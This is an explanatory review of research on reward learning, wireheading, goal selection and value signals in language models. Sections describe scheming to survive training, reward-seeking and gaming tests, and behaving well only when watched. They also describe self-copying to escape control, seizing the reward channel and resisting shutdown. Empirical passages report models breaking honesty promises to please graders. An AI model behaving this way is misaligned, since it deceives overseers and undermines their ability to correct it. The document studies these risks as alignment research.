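The agent can also skip Bayes' rule and treat the observation as the reward in ordinary temporal-difference learning. If it keeps a table of values, as the corridor robot does, it still learns the correct values under the usual conditions, provided that the signal is right on average. With $\theta^*$ for the true parameter, this means

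$$\mathbb{E}[o_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t,s_{t+1},\theta^*] = u_{\theta^*}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}).$$

Suppose an apple has a basic value of 1 and produces a signal of 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. The errors cancel out over time, so the estimate settles around 1. De Font-Reaulx illustrates failure with an agent for whom healthy eating has basic value but whose signal responds to sugar. If a doughnut has a basic value of 0.2 but always produces a signal of 2, the estimate rises to 2, and eating more doughnuts can't correct it.

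### Would a rational agent fake the evidence?

De Font-Reaulx argues that a rational agent of this kind would not wirehead, because doing so would create misleading evidence about what it wants. The faulty charger can be used to test this argument. Suppose the corridor robot is 90 per cent confident that only deliveries have basic value, and gives a 10 per cent chance that standing at the charger does instead. It then receives a signal of 1 at the charger. It is certain that this signal would appear if standing there had value, and otherwise gives only a 5 per cent chance to a fault that would produce it. The odds in favour of deliveries fall from 9:1 to 0.45:1, so the robot is now about 69 per cent confident that standing at the charger has value.

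If an engineer had told the robot about the fault beforehand, the signal would have been equally likely either way, so the odds would have stayed at 9:1. The same is true if the robot crosses the wires itself. It gains nothing by crossing them, so the argument works for this robot.

A robot that uses temporal-difference learning has no protection against wireheading, because it treats the signal as reward whatever the source. De Font-Reaulx includes this version of the robot to show that evidentialism doesn't require Bayes' rule, but the argument against wireheading applies only to agents that can reason about where their evidence comes from.

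Even the robot that uses Bayes' rule will avoid wireheading only if it starts out giving little weight to the possibility that the signal itself has basic value, because seeing the signal cannot count against that possibility. The comparison with vision is also incomplete. An optical illusion misleads the viewer about a real distance, but de Font-Reaulx leaves open whether anything in the world makes an estimate of basic value accurate. The argument is therefore better as advice on how to design an agent than as a prediction about agents that training happens to produce.

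### When a planner comes to want the signal

In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes expects wireheading to depend on the details of learning. He imagines a planner that acts on its desires and a simple process he calls a demon that edits them. If the planner values an outcome at 10 points but the reward turns out to be −5, the demon makes the outcome less desirable. The demon doesn't understand the world, so it might adjust the desirability of whatever the planner was thinking about at the time. If the planner was thinking about its reward signal when an unexpected reward arrived, it could come to want the signal.

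Byrnes distinguishes a weak drive to wirehead, in which the agent wants more reward, all else being equal, from a strong one, in which it wants nothing else. He thinks almost all people have a weak drive at most. Food, friendship and many other things also get credit for rewards, so the desire for the reward signal has to compete with the desire for them.

Timing can also prevent the drive from forming. If credit goes mainly to whatever came just before an unexpected reward, the reward signal itself arrives slightly too late to get much of it. The learning process may also favour some explanations of the reward over others, such as simple sights and sounds over abstract ideas.

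The order in which the agent learns things may matter more. Children learn that sweets are rewarding long before they hear about signals in the brain. By then, sweets already predict the reward, so there is no prediction error to drive further learning. Byrnes calls this "finders keepers". Similarly, once the corridor robot correctly expects a reward of 1 for entering cell 5, learning that a counter in its memory records the reward will not make it want to raise the counter.

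By the same reasoning, a language model that was already thinking about its score when it received its first rewards could come to want the score before it acquired narrower motives.

An agent may also seize its reward channel without wanting reward. A planner that wants to keep its present desires has a reason to stop the reward signal from changing them, and Byrnes expects it to do so by default. If a robot grabbed the remote control that has its reward button, an observer could not tell from this alone whether the robot wanted to press the button or to stop anyone else from pressing it.

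### Motives that score equally well

Different motives can also produce the same behaviour throughout training. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, analyse this with a graph of causes and effects. They use "cognitive pattern" for any computation inside an AI system that influences its actions. A pattern gains influence if the actions it favours lead training to strengthen it. For an agent that writes code, a simplified version of the graph is:

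$$\text{actions} \to \text{tests passed and ratings} \to \text{reward} \to \text{influence after training} \to \text{long-term results}$$

The ratings come from a second model that scores the agent's work. "Influence after training" means how much the pattern affects what the system does once people are using it.

Suppose a task has ten tests, one of which contains a mistake, so correct code passes only nine. A system that simply wants to write correct code as its developers intended will score nine. Three other kinds of motive can lead to a score of ten:

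| Motive | What the system wants | Why it passes the faulty test |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | A high reward | Passing the test raises the reward |
| Scheming | A long-term result, such as power | A high reward helps its motives survive training, so that it can pursue the result later |
| A mixture of narrower motives | Code that works, and special treatment for any test that still fails | The second motive covers the case that the first one misses |

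Training responds only to behaviour, so it strengthens all three motives equally, but the flaw in the reward puts the intended motive at a disadvantage. Mallen and Shlegeris note that developers can reduce this disadvantage by improving the tests, or by changing the instructions during training so that they ask for the behaviour that gets rewarded.

Whether training strengthens a motive can also depend on what the system can do. Suppose a system wants a high number in the file that records its rewards. If the only way to raise the number is to pass tests, training will strengthen this motive. But if the system can edit the file without changing the reward used in training, it will get the high number, but training will not strengthen the motive.

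Reward-seekers are one kind of what Mallen and Shlegeris call fitness-seekers, systems that want influence after training for its own sake or want something that comes shortly before it in the graph. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* notes that a system might want to be deployed whether or not deployment brings it reward.

An "honest test" could reveal the difference. Developers would truthfully offer the system a high reward for doing something harmful, and the system would know that they would then try to remove that tendency. A reward-seeker should accept, while a system that wants to be deployed, or a schemer that needs to be, should refuse. The test works only if the system believes the offer. Redwood Research also warns that repeatedly training against problems that such tests reveal could produce systems that are better at hiding them.

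### What else decides between them

If several motives lead to equally high scores, something else has to determine which one a system acquires. Mallen and Shlegeris list several factors, which point in different directions:

- What the system learned from text before reinforcement learning. Many current models probably finish training without ever trying some of the cheats that would have raised their reward, so training cannot strengthen those cheats.
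- Simplicity. A single goal that applies everywhere may take fewer parameters to represent than many narrow ones, and it also works in unfamiliar situations. This favours reward-seekers and schemers over mixtures.
- The number of possible goals. Almost any long-term goal can lead to scheming, so there are far more possible schemers than reward-seekers. A commenter on the essay replies that counting goals proves nothing without an account of which ones neural networks tend to learn.
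- Speed. A schemer has to work out why reward serves its long-term goal, whereas a reward-seeker can skip that step. Narrow habits may be faster still.
- Disuse. If a schemer never needs to do anything in training except get reward, the rest of its goal may fade until only reward-seeking remains.

Developers also test systems before releasing them and may train them again if they dislike the results. Some motives may depend on early accidents. For example, a system that loses reward for a crude cheat at the start of training might never try a subtler one that would have worked. Mallen and Shlegeris accept that their graph would be little help if such accidents were decisive. They don't estimate how much each factor counts, so the model is better at explaining why several outcomes are possible than at predicting which will happen.

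Mallen later added that the model leaves out reflection, the effect of a system's own deliberation on its motives, and that this might be the most important influence. Redwood Research gives two reasons why fitness-seeking might not survive reflection. First, "reward" has no clear meaning in many situations outside training, such as when the system controls the reward process itself. Second, a system with even a slight interest in the distant future has a reason to preserve that interest, whereas wanting reward on the current task gives it no reason to preserve anything. A system could therefore leave training as a reward-seeker and later come to want something else.

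### Evidence from language models

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (May 2026) reports that current AI systems routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing code that works only for the tests or playing down problems in their work. It describes this behaviour as increasingly similar to fitness-seeking, though still somewhat incoherent, and cites examples that Ryan Greenblatt found in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. However, a mixture of narrower motives could produce the same cheating. Turner also regards cheating on a test as an unintended way of doing the task, not as pursuit of the reward signal for its own sake.

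A better test is to change what a model believes about its reward and see whether its behaviour changes to match. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did this by training models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one experiment, one copy of a model was trained on documents in which the grader (the automated process that scores its work) preferred one style of code and users preferred another. A second copy was trained on documents with these preferences swapped. If both copies use the style they believe the grader prefers, the model is following the grader. The researchers avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, because a capable model might recognise a test and give the answer it thought the testers wanted.

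The documents had to describe a conflict between the grader's preferences and someone else's. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read only that European law required a certain style. It concluded that the leadership would want to obey the law, and changed its code accordingly. Similarly, a model that writes what its grader prefers might be assuming that users want the same thing.

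Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, which they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please every time. It was less reliable elsewhere. On three of four broader coding evaluations, the version trained to please users showed no clear preference for users over the grader, as a comment on the online summary of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* points out.

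They then tested snapshots of OpenAI's model o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later snapshots followed the grader more than earlier ones. Their choices between users, leadership and European law changed comparatively little, so the models were not just becoming more obedient to any authority in the documents.

Another experiment made the models choose between keeping a promise to be honest and breaking it to finish a task:

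| Snapshot | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing (%) | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 24 |
| Late | 87 | 9 |

In each case, the documents said OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. Before reading any of the documents, the late snapshot had broken its promise at about the same rate, 87 per cent. Believing that the grader rewarded finishing therefore didn't make it less honest, but it became far more honest when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty.

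These results are evidence against the idea that reward produces only fixed habits. As in a devaluation test, the behaviour changed when the model's beliefs about an outcome changed, without any new rewards. A separate comparison suggests that learning to cheat strengthens the tendency to follow the grader's preference. The average shift towards that preference was 86 percentage points in a version of gpt-oss-120b trained to exploit flaws in its tests, compared with 33 in the original.

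The method cannot distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from a schemer that wants approval in order to avoid being changed. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking. The experiments also did not offer Turner's choice between reward and a finished task. In the honesty experiment, finishing the task was one of the things the grader might reward.

Models from other developers show signs of similar reasoning. Højmark and colleagues report that when Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity, it found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of a grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training, but the effects were mostly superficial.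 Passages from Anthropic's report, quoted in a reader's comment on *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, describe changes in habits of style and presentation but no egregious increase in misaligned behaviour.

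## Training a goal with reward or choosing one already represented

A designer can try to give a learning agent a particular motive by training it with reward, or can let the agent learn about the world first and then make one of its learned concepts the goal. Reward is the usual method, but it can leave the designer unsure what goal the trained system has learned.

### How reward shapes desires

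Byrnes works on what he calls brain-like AGI (artificial general intelligence), a hypothetical system that could invent technologies and run complex projects by learning roughly as a human brain does. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), he separates the planner, which also learns facts about the world, from the process that edits its desires, as he does in his account of wireheading. For example, hearing that Kampala is the capital of Uganda teaches someone a fact without changing their desires, while trying a new activity and enjoying it gives them a new desire.

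The editing of the agent's desires resembles temporal-difference learning. It depends on a reward function written by programmers, which stays fixed while the agent learns. Each update makes the desires predict reward a little better, a process Byrnes calls *sculpting*. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he describes the choice of reward function as by far the most important place for programmers to intervene.

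However, programmers have to write the reward function before the agent has learned any concepts. A few lines of code can give a reward whenever a sensor detects sugar, but there is no sensor for human flourishing. The trained agent may well have a concept of human flourishing, but this is a pattern of activity somewhere in a large network, and the programmers cannot know in advance where.

The same problem arises in evolution. *Reward Function Design* points out that genes can build a circuit that detects a big spider in view, but not one that directly detects a person's belief that a spider is nearby and out of sight. If spiders were unpleasant only when seen, people would learn to deal with them by closing their eyes. Byrnes thinks the brain solves this with a predictor that learns which thoughts accompany the sight of a spider. The predictor can then set off the same unpleasant signal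 when the person merely thinks of one.

Byrnes has ideas for using reward to install some goals, such as concrete goals that the agent's code can check immediately or goals about people's feelings. He does not know how to install a complicated goal described in words, such as doing what people would want if they knew more.

### Confusing reward with value

Developers can learn the rule from people's choices instead of writing all of it by hand, but people choose things partly for what they lead to. In an example from Marklund and colleagues, Alice picks vegetables over ice cream because she wants to be healthy. An assistant that mistakes the vegetables' high value for high reward will conclude that she enjoys them and cook more of them, when it should be looking for a healthier ice cream.

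In the mathematical version, the learned reward $\hat r$ is a mixture of the true reward $r$ and the value $V$, where β is the share of value:

$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V$$

Their main example has three states and could describe a warehouse robot. The robot waits for orders, with a 1 per cent chance at each step that one arrives. It then goes to a shelf, for a reward of −1. On the next step it can either make a delivery, for a reward of 100, and return to waiting, or stay at the shelf, for a reward of −1 per step. A robot that delivers every order receives a total reward of 99 in an average cycle of 102 steps, or 0.97 per step.

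The shelf has a reward of −1 but a value of about 97 relative to waiting, because a delivery is only one step away. If the learned reward is 97 per cent true reward and 3 per cent value, a step at the shelf earns 0.97 × (−1) + 0.03 × 97, or about 1.94. The robot can earn this at every step by staying there.

| Share of value in the learned reward | Learned reward per step for delivering | Learned reward per step for staying at the shelf | True reward per step of the policy that scores higher |
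|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.97 | −1 | 0.97 |
| 2% | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| 3% | 1.00 | 1.94 | −1 |

With 2 per cent value in the mixture, the robot still works perfectly. With 3 per cent, it stays at the shelf forever, which earns the lowest possible true reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed share of value, however small, has this effect if the final reward is large enough and the opportunity to earn it is rare enough.

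Potential-based shaping avoids the problem because it rewards the agent only for moving to a more valuable state, so a robot that stayed at the shelf would earn nothing extra.

The theorem covers only this example, and Marklund and colleagues expect their exact definition of the mixture to be too strict for real systems. But they think the same problem could arise wherever an agent can rarely revisit the states with high reward and can easily stay in a state that leads to them. In a 2018 experiment, agents played the video game Montezuma's Revenge using a reward learned from people. To finish the level, the player has to get past a ladder and fetch a key, but the agents climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

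In one hypothetical case, people want an agent to shut itself down, but a learned reward might also favour steps towards shutting down. The agent could then stay running to keep taking those steps.

The usual way of learning from choices makes this confusion likely. It shows people pairs of short clips and assumes that they prefer the clip with more reward in it. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people actually choose by value, and each clip lasts a single step, the method learns the value function itself instead of the reward. Longer clips produce a mixture. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, describes a remedy, which is to assume that people judge a clip by its rewards plus the value of the state in which it ends:

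$$\text{score} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_T)$$

The algorithm then learns $r$ and $V$ separately. This should help, but in the warehouse the separation would have to be about 98 per cent accurate.

### Rewards that depend only on behaviour

Byrnes thinks most reward functions have a different flaw, which would remain even if they contained no value. In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he calls a reward function *behaviourist* if it depends only on what the agent visibly does and on the state of the world. Examples include a game score and a model that scores a chatbot's answers. The alternative is a reward that also depends on what the agent is thinking.

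Such a reward does not distinguish a penalty for breaking a rule from a penalty for getting caught. Suppose a warehouse robot can throw parcels instead of carrying them. It gets a reward of 1 for the time saved, or −5 if a supervisor notices. The supervisor notices nine throws out of ten, so the average reward for a throw is 0.9 × (−5) + 0.1 × 1 = −4.4. A robot that cannot tell when the supervisor is watching will learn never to throw, but one that can tell will learn a separate value for each case, −5 and 1, and will throw parcels whenever it is unwatched. If the supervisor notices 99 per cent of throws, the average falls to −4.94, but the reward for an unseen throw is still 1.

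Byrnes expects a very capable system to generalise from small violations like this to scheming, by which he means pretending to cooperate while looking for chances to escape control or do serious harm. For example, it might secretly copy itself onto the internet, where the copy could gather money and power. This would help with almost any goal. If the original wanted to win video games, for instance, the copy could buy it more computing power.

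He answers several objections:

- Developers could set traps and punish the system for falling into them. Byrnes replies that a prisoner who has failed to escape several times does not stop wanting to leave. If a riot leaves the gates open and the guards dead, the prisoner will go. Traps teach the system which opportunities are real.
- "Follow the rules" is simpler than "follow the rules unless nobody will notice", so training might favour it. But learning systems already handle exceptions when these help to predict reward. In Pac-Man, touching a ghost is bad unless the ghost has turned blue.
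- Rewards usually cover a short period, and seizing power would take too long to pay off. Byrnes answers that a planner can care about results far beyond its training experience. His ten-year-old has a thirty-year career plan.
- Developers already train language models on people's ratings without producing models that want to launch coups. Byrnes argues that these models got most of their abilities from predicting text, so reward had less influence on them. He adds that models trained on tasks with automatically checked answers have often lied and cheated.

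Byrnes's weakest reply is to the suggestion that supervision could improve along with the agent. He says that AI assistants will never catch every violation, so the agent will still learn to want to avoid getting caught. A commenter objects that the assistants only have to be good enough to prevent systematic exploitation, and that Byrnes treats the cheat as perfect and the supervisors as flawed. Byrnes answers that his claim is about what the agent would like to do, not whether it will get the chance. This makes the claim easier to defend but less alarming, since good supervision might still prevent the harm.

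### Rewards that depend on thoughts

Byrnes's main example of a reward that depends on thoughts is human compassion. He imagines a supernatural being who offers to make a bubble tea for his spouse in exchange for destroying a distant planet of peaceful aliens. Nobody would find out, but he would refuse, because the thought of the aliens' suffering is itself unpleasant.

Compassion alone is not enough, because a system rewarded only for believing that people felt good might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. Byrnes would therefore add a reward based on approval, which in people leads to pride in being honest and helpful. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), he worries most that such instincts may work well only in agents that live at human speed among others of similar power.

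Byrnes thinks some rewards that depend on an agent's internal state, such as curiosity, make misalignment worse. A commenter asks why an agent could not learn to fake the internal signs of sincerity, just as it learns to hide bad behaviour. Byrnes partly agrees, and says he has not explained clearly enough why his argument against behaviourist rewards does not also apply to human-like ones. Until he does, the case against behaviourist rewards is stronger than the case for the alternative.

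### Too much sculpting or too little

The more closely an agent's desires come to match its reward function, the more closely they also match the function's mistakes. If the function rewards people's approval, an agent whose desires match it too closely might kidnap people's families to force them to approve. It might also wirehead, which means taking control of its own reward signal.

Programmers could try to prevent this by stopping the updates. Freezing the corridor robot's desires early would protect it from the faulty charger, but the robot would never adapt if the drop moved. Stopping the updates reduces the risk of what alignment researchers call "specification gaming", in which an agent exploits flaws in a reward, but increases the risk of "goal misgeneralisation", in which learned desires lead an agent astray in new situations.

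Programmers could stop training after the agent has learned the intended goal and before it has learned the flaws only if agents learn in that order, which Byrnes doubts. An agent might learn "don't get caught misleading people" before "don't mislead people", because people show annoyance when they catch the agent misleading them.

He suggests that the brain pauses only some updates. In his account, a predictor learns to recognise other people from faces, voices and touch. It updates only when people are present but still responds to thoughts about absent people, so people do not gradually learn that an absent friend's suffering doesn't matter.

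An agent can also limit how reward shapes its desires. Byrnes has never smoked because he doesn't want to become addicted, so his brain has never learned that cigarettes are rewarding. A planner that seizes its reward channel to protect its present desires has the same motive. This self-protection is useful if the desires are good and dangerous if they are bad. Byrnes doesn't think it is inevitable, because people often welcome the way their desires change with age.

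A frozen agent is also harder to predict than an over-sculpted one, because its desires depend on what it happened to learn first, and possibly on the random numbers used in training. With an over-sculpted agent, programmers can at least study the reward function and ask what would maximise it.

### Choosing a goal from learned concepts

If programmers are going to freeze a desire, they might do better to choose it themselves. *Goals selected from learned knowledge* (Herd, 2024) proposes letting a system learn concepts by any effective method and then selecting some of them as its goals. Herd compares this to teaching an alien what kindness is. The alien might see many examples of people helping each other and still learn a slightly different idea, such as charity with a negative connotation. If the teacher could read the alien's mind, it would be easier to wait until the alien was thinking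 of kindness and then tell it that this was the idea the teacher meant.

Herd groups three earlier ideas under this heading:

- In *Plan for mediocre alignment* (2023), Byrnes proposes changing the critic in an actor-critic agent. The programmers get the agent to think about human flourishing, record which parts of the network are active, and strengthen the connections from those parts to the critic's signal for "good".
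- John Wentworth's "retarget the search" assumes that a trained network contains a general process for finding ways to reach a target. The programmers locate that process and the concept they want, and make the concept the target.
- A language model agent can receive its goal in ordinary words. Herd's example is to pursue human flourishing first and make its owner a lot of money second.

Each method separates learning what something is from wanting it. A child also learns what hitting means before caring whether it is wrong, but a parent can only say that hitting is bad and hope the child cares. Herd calls this "goal suggestion". Editing an agent's critic would instead set the concept's value directly.

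Herd also thinks prediction teaches better concepts than reward does. A system that predicts the next part of a video can compare its whole prediction with what happened, whereas a reward is only one number. He admits he knows of no rigorous comparison of the two. The plan also requires stopping the training after the system has learned useful concepts but before it can resist its programmers. Herd expects this to work because networks have so far learned at a fairly predictable rate.

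### Finding the right concept

The programmers may select the wrong thing. Byrnes himself asks, in his plan, how they would know that the recorded activity represents human flourishing and not a person saying "human flourishing" in a video.

Suppose programmers record the network's activity while it is shown a film about a thriving town, in which a narrator says "human flourishing". Neuron A responds to people doing well, and neuron B responds to the phrase. If the programmers raise the strength of each neuron's connection to the critic from 0 to 5, a plan that helps people gets a score of 5. A plan to play a recording of the phrase also gets 5, and it is much easier to carry out. A second film without the narrator would distinguish the two neurons, because only neuron A would respond. But the programmers would have to anticipate every such confusion, much as they have to anticipate every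 flaw in a reward function.

Herd replies, in part, that programmers could practise on a system less capable than a person, making several attempts in isolation and checking the results with interpretability tools. He accepts that a deceptive system could still fool them if the tools were not good enough.

He also recommends a simpler target than human flourishing, such as making sure that a particular team can shut the model down for adjustments. He thinks current language models adequately understand that goal, though they may not understand human flourishing in every context. Of the three methods, he prefers the language model agent because people can read its goal and much of its reasoning. He notes that the words do not always match the underlying computation, so developers would need other checks.

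### When the concept changes

Even a goal made from the right concept may change, because in Byrnes's account concepts are loose bundles of associations that shift as an agent learns. For example, an agent that wants to be helpful might be able to persuade an unhappy religious fundamentalist to give up the faith. Doing so fits some associations of helpfulness and conflicts with others. A person would think about the case and notice how different answers felt, but an agent without human social instincts would have to settle it in some other way, and Byrnes cannot predict how.

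He thinks people underestimate this problem because "human flourishing" is partly another way of saying "good". When people ask whether some strange future would count as flourishing, they consult their own moral feelings, so the concept seems to work in every case.

A commenter replies that Anthropic's Claude Opus models already reason in detail about unfamiliar moral cases, using intuitions they must have acquired in training. The commenter also argues that people learn much of their morality from culture, since concern for distant strangers was rare for most of history and many people lived beside slaves without objecting. Byrnes had anticipated part of this reply, arguing that science fiction and people's reactions to it are common in training text, so a strange scenario may not be new to the model. Neither side has a test that would settle the question, since it concerns situations that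 nobody has yet described.

A more precise goal might avoid the problem. But it would have to stay precise in any future the agent could create, be safe for a powerful system to pursue single-mindedly, and help protect society from other dangerous systems. Byrnes knows of no concept that meets all three conditions.

An agent might change its own beliefs so that "human flourishing" meant hydrogen, which is plentiful, but this worry seems less serious. Byrnes replies that the agent would judge this plan by its present desires. A person who loves the moon would not respond to a threat against it by taping a paper circle to the ceiling and learning to call that the moon. However, a reader notes that people fool themselves in this way all the time.

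Herd thinks some uncertainty about meaning is unavoidable in any system built from deep networks. He therefore expects developers to choose a goal like "do what I mean, and check with me", which lets people correct the agent when its understanding changes. The original choice of goal then matters less, though the agent still has to understand what counts as checking.

### Whether reward also selects concepts

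The contrast between the two methods may not be sharp. A commenter on Herd's proposal notes that when developers use reward to train a language model that already has concepts, the training may mostly select among them. Herd agrees, and says that "explicit goal selection" might have been a better name. He sees the remaining difference as that reward selects a poorly specified goal, such as doing things that people like in certain contexts. This also explains why he does not count methods that apply written principles through reinforcement learning as examples of his approach.

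Byrnes came to a similar view after first treating planting desires and designing reward functions as separate plans. By 2025 he saw them as two points on a spectrum, with planted desires at the "under-sculpted" end, where reward does less to shape the agent's desires. He thinks both have severe problems. In 2023 he did not know whether his plan for planting desires would lead to a good future, and by 2026 he was much more pessimistic about it than about designing a reward function. Nobody has tried either plan on the kind of system he has in mind, because it does not exist yet.

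For a designer who has to choose, the main practical differences are these:

| | Training with reward | Choosing a learned concept |
|---|---|---|
| Legibility | People can read a reward rule written by hand, but must infer what the agent came to want | People can read a goal written in words; for one set inside a network, they depend on interpretability tools |
| Correction after deployment | Requires a new reward and further experience, which the agent may avoid | Can be immediate, by rewriting the goal or resetting the connection, if the agent allows it |
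| Dependence on a world model | None for simple rewards, which programmers can write before training | High, because the agent must already have the right concept |
| Typical failure | The agent exploits a flaw in the reward or learns to avoid getting caught | The agent pursues a similar but wrong concept, or the concept changes as the agent learns |

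## Goals and steering signals inside language models

Developers train language models with reward and also give them goals in words. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or part of a word. It becomes an agent when software turns its output into actions, such as running code or moving a robot.

A goal specification can enter such an agent through its prompt or through its training. The prompt is the text the model receives before it responds, and changing it can redirect the agent immediately, as changing a goal condition can redirect a planner. For training, developers can write principles in a document, such as Anthropic's constitution on how its Claude models should behave, and use it to produce and judge training material. Editing this document has no effect until they train the model again.

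Control signals can act as reward during training or as the network's own internal activity while the model is running. Each layer of the network represents every token as a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, and changing these numbers in a particular direction can make some kinds of output more likely. Researchers test such directions by adding a chosen vector to the activity and observing how the model's behaviour changes, a method called *activation steering*.

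Researchers also use *probes*, small networks trained to read a fact from a larger network's activity. A successful probe shows that the activity contains the information, but the model may not use it.

### Following a goal in the prompt

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies how GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with public weights, moves toward a goal in a maze. The prompt contains a map of the maze, with letters marking the agent and the goal, and an instruction to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. The model sees the whole map and chooses one move at a time.

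The researchers generated 300 mazes, used a search algorithm to work out the best moves, and ran the model ten times on each maze. The model chose a best move 97 per cent of the time in mazes 7 cells wide and 79 per cent of the time in mazes 15 cells wide. It was always right in mazes with no inner walls, but only 67 per cent of the time in the densest mazes.

Rotating the map, reflecting it, or swapping the start and the goal made no statistically significant difference. The swap is the most informative change because it reverses the route while leaving the maze equally difficult. The model went to the goal's new position, as a planner would, so the prompt works as a goal specification.

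However, factors other than the stated goal also influenced the model's moves. In some mazes the model had to fetch a key to open a door, and it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The prompt may also have contributed, because it included a long explanation of how keys open doors.

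### Reading a map from the model's activity

Arghal and colleagues then trained probes to reconstruct the maze from the model's activity just before it began to reason. The best probe identified about 70 per cent of cells correctly. It usually labelled the true goal cell as the goal, but also gave that label to several nearby cells. Its best prediction of the goal's position was less than two steps off on average, even in the largest mazes.

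The model's wrong moves might have been right for an imprecise internal map of the maze. To check, the researchers worked out the best moves on the map reconstructed by the probe. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on this map. Some of these matches must be coincidences, since there are only four possible moves and often more than one is good. Overall, 87 per cent of the model's moves were right in the real maze, compared with 82.5 per cent on the reconstructed map. The probe therefore missed some of the model's information about the maze.

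Another probe predicted the next ten moves at once from the model's activity. Before the model reasoned, the probe got the next move right 41.5 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. Its accuracy rose to 66.5 per cent after the reasoning, when the model had usually chosen a move. The probe got the first five moves all correct at most 7.3 per cent of the time, using activity from before the reasoning. Random guessing would do so 0.1 per cent of the time, but this is an easy standard to beat because real routes are not random.

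A probe could also compute a likely route itself from the positions of the agent and the goal. Larger probes should be better at this, but the largest one did not consistently do best, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

Finally, the researchers tested whether changing the activity would change the next move. They ran the model on two versions of a maze with the agent or the goal in different places, then copied activity from one run into the other. Copying a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts. Copying every layer changed it, at least for the tokens that describe the maze and the token just before the answer. But replacing all the activity for the maze description is almost the same as showing the model a different maze, so this reveals little about where a goal might be represented.

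The study shows that the model follows a goal description and that probes can recover the goal's approximate position from its activity. The study does not identify an internal state that passes Ward's test, which requires the state to bring about an outcome through different behaviours. The probe may have detected only the position of a letter on a map, as it did for the walls. Researchers could test this by adding a second marked cell to the maze and telling the model to ignore it. If probes found both cells equally well, finding the goal's position would not show that the model represents it as a goal.

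### Neurons that predict success

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for something like a critic's value estimate. They used temporal-difference learning to train a probe to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. The probe's accuracy hardly fell when they removed its least important inputs, even when less than 1 per cent of the numbers in a layer remained. They call each number a neuron and the most important ones *value neurons*.

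A probe that reads value neurons before the model starts answering predicts only moderately well whether the answer will be correct. Given one question the model will get right and one it will get wrong, the probe scores the first higher about 67 per cent of the time, averaged over four models and two sets of questions. Guessing would achieve 50 per cent, and question length alone achieves 62 per cent. For the smallest model, length was the better predictor on both sets. Value neurons may therefore partly reflect how hard a question looks.

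Xu and colleagues also looked for neurons that track prediction errors, which they call *dopamine neurons* by analogy with the brain. They divided each answer into paragraphs and had the model complete the answer several times from each break. If 2 of 10 completions succeed when started before a paragraph and 7 of 10 succeed when started after it, the paragraph has a prediction error of about 0.5. A probe learned to predict these errors from the model's activity, and again a small share of the neurons was enough. In the published examples, the activity of one of these neurons peaks when the model finds a crucial step and dips when the model makes a mistake.

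A search program can use the signal to improve the model's accuracy. In one experiment, the model wrote four versions of each paragraph, and the program kept the one that the probe scored highest. This raised average accuracy on maths problems to 72.3 per cent, compared with 66.1 per cent when the program chose at random. However, the model might not use the signal when working alone.

To find out whether a model needs its value neurons, Xu and colleagues set the top 1 per cent to zero in one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model that had been trained by reinforcement learning. They repeated this for four early layers and compared the results with several other ways of choosing neurons:

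| Neurons set to zero | Average accuracy on maths problems (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 75.2 |
| Value neurons | 20.3 |
| Random neurons | 74.6 |
| Neurons that best predict the next token | 76.4 |
| Neurons with the largest weights | 71.6 |
| Neurons chosen by Wanda, a standard pruning method | 65.8 |

In one of these layers, they compared value neurons with four kinds of unusually influential components identified in earlier research. The largest fall for any of these was 9.4 percentage points, compared with 38.2 for value neurons. Removing value neurons from the same layer hardly affected accuracy on simple factual questions. It rose by 3.6 points on one set and fell by 3 on another.

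These results show that the neurons matter for reasoning, but not that this is because they represent value. A maths solution is much longer than a factual answer, so a small disturbance has more chances to derail it. Xu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary. They note that training the probe on different answers might select different neurons, and that some of the selected neurons may simply have large activity. They thank Nell Watson for an independent replication but do not give its results.

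The study therefore provides evidence that the model contains information about expected success, but does not yet establish that this information acts as a steering signal. Raising or lowering the estimate would test this better than destroying it. If the estimate guides behaviour, artificially lowering it should make the model abandon a sound approach sooner. Xu and colleagues suggest steering these neurons as a next step. The study also provides no evidence of a represented goal, because an estimate that an answer will probably succeed does not describe the answer.

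Similar signals can appear without reward training. The value neurons in the 7-billion-parameter model overlap with those in its version from before reinforcement learning far more than chance would predict. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2025) had already reported temporal-difference learning inside Meta's Llama 3 70B as it learned to solve problems from examples in its prompt.

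### Emotion concepts in Claude

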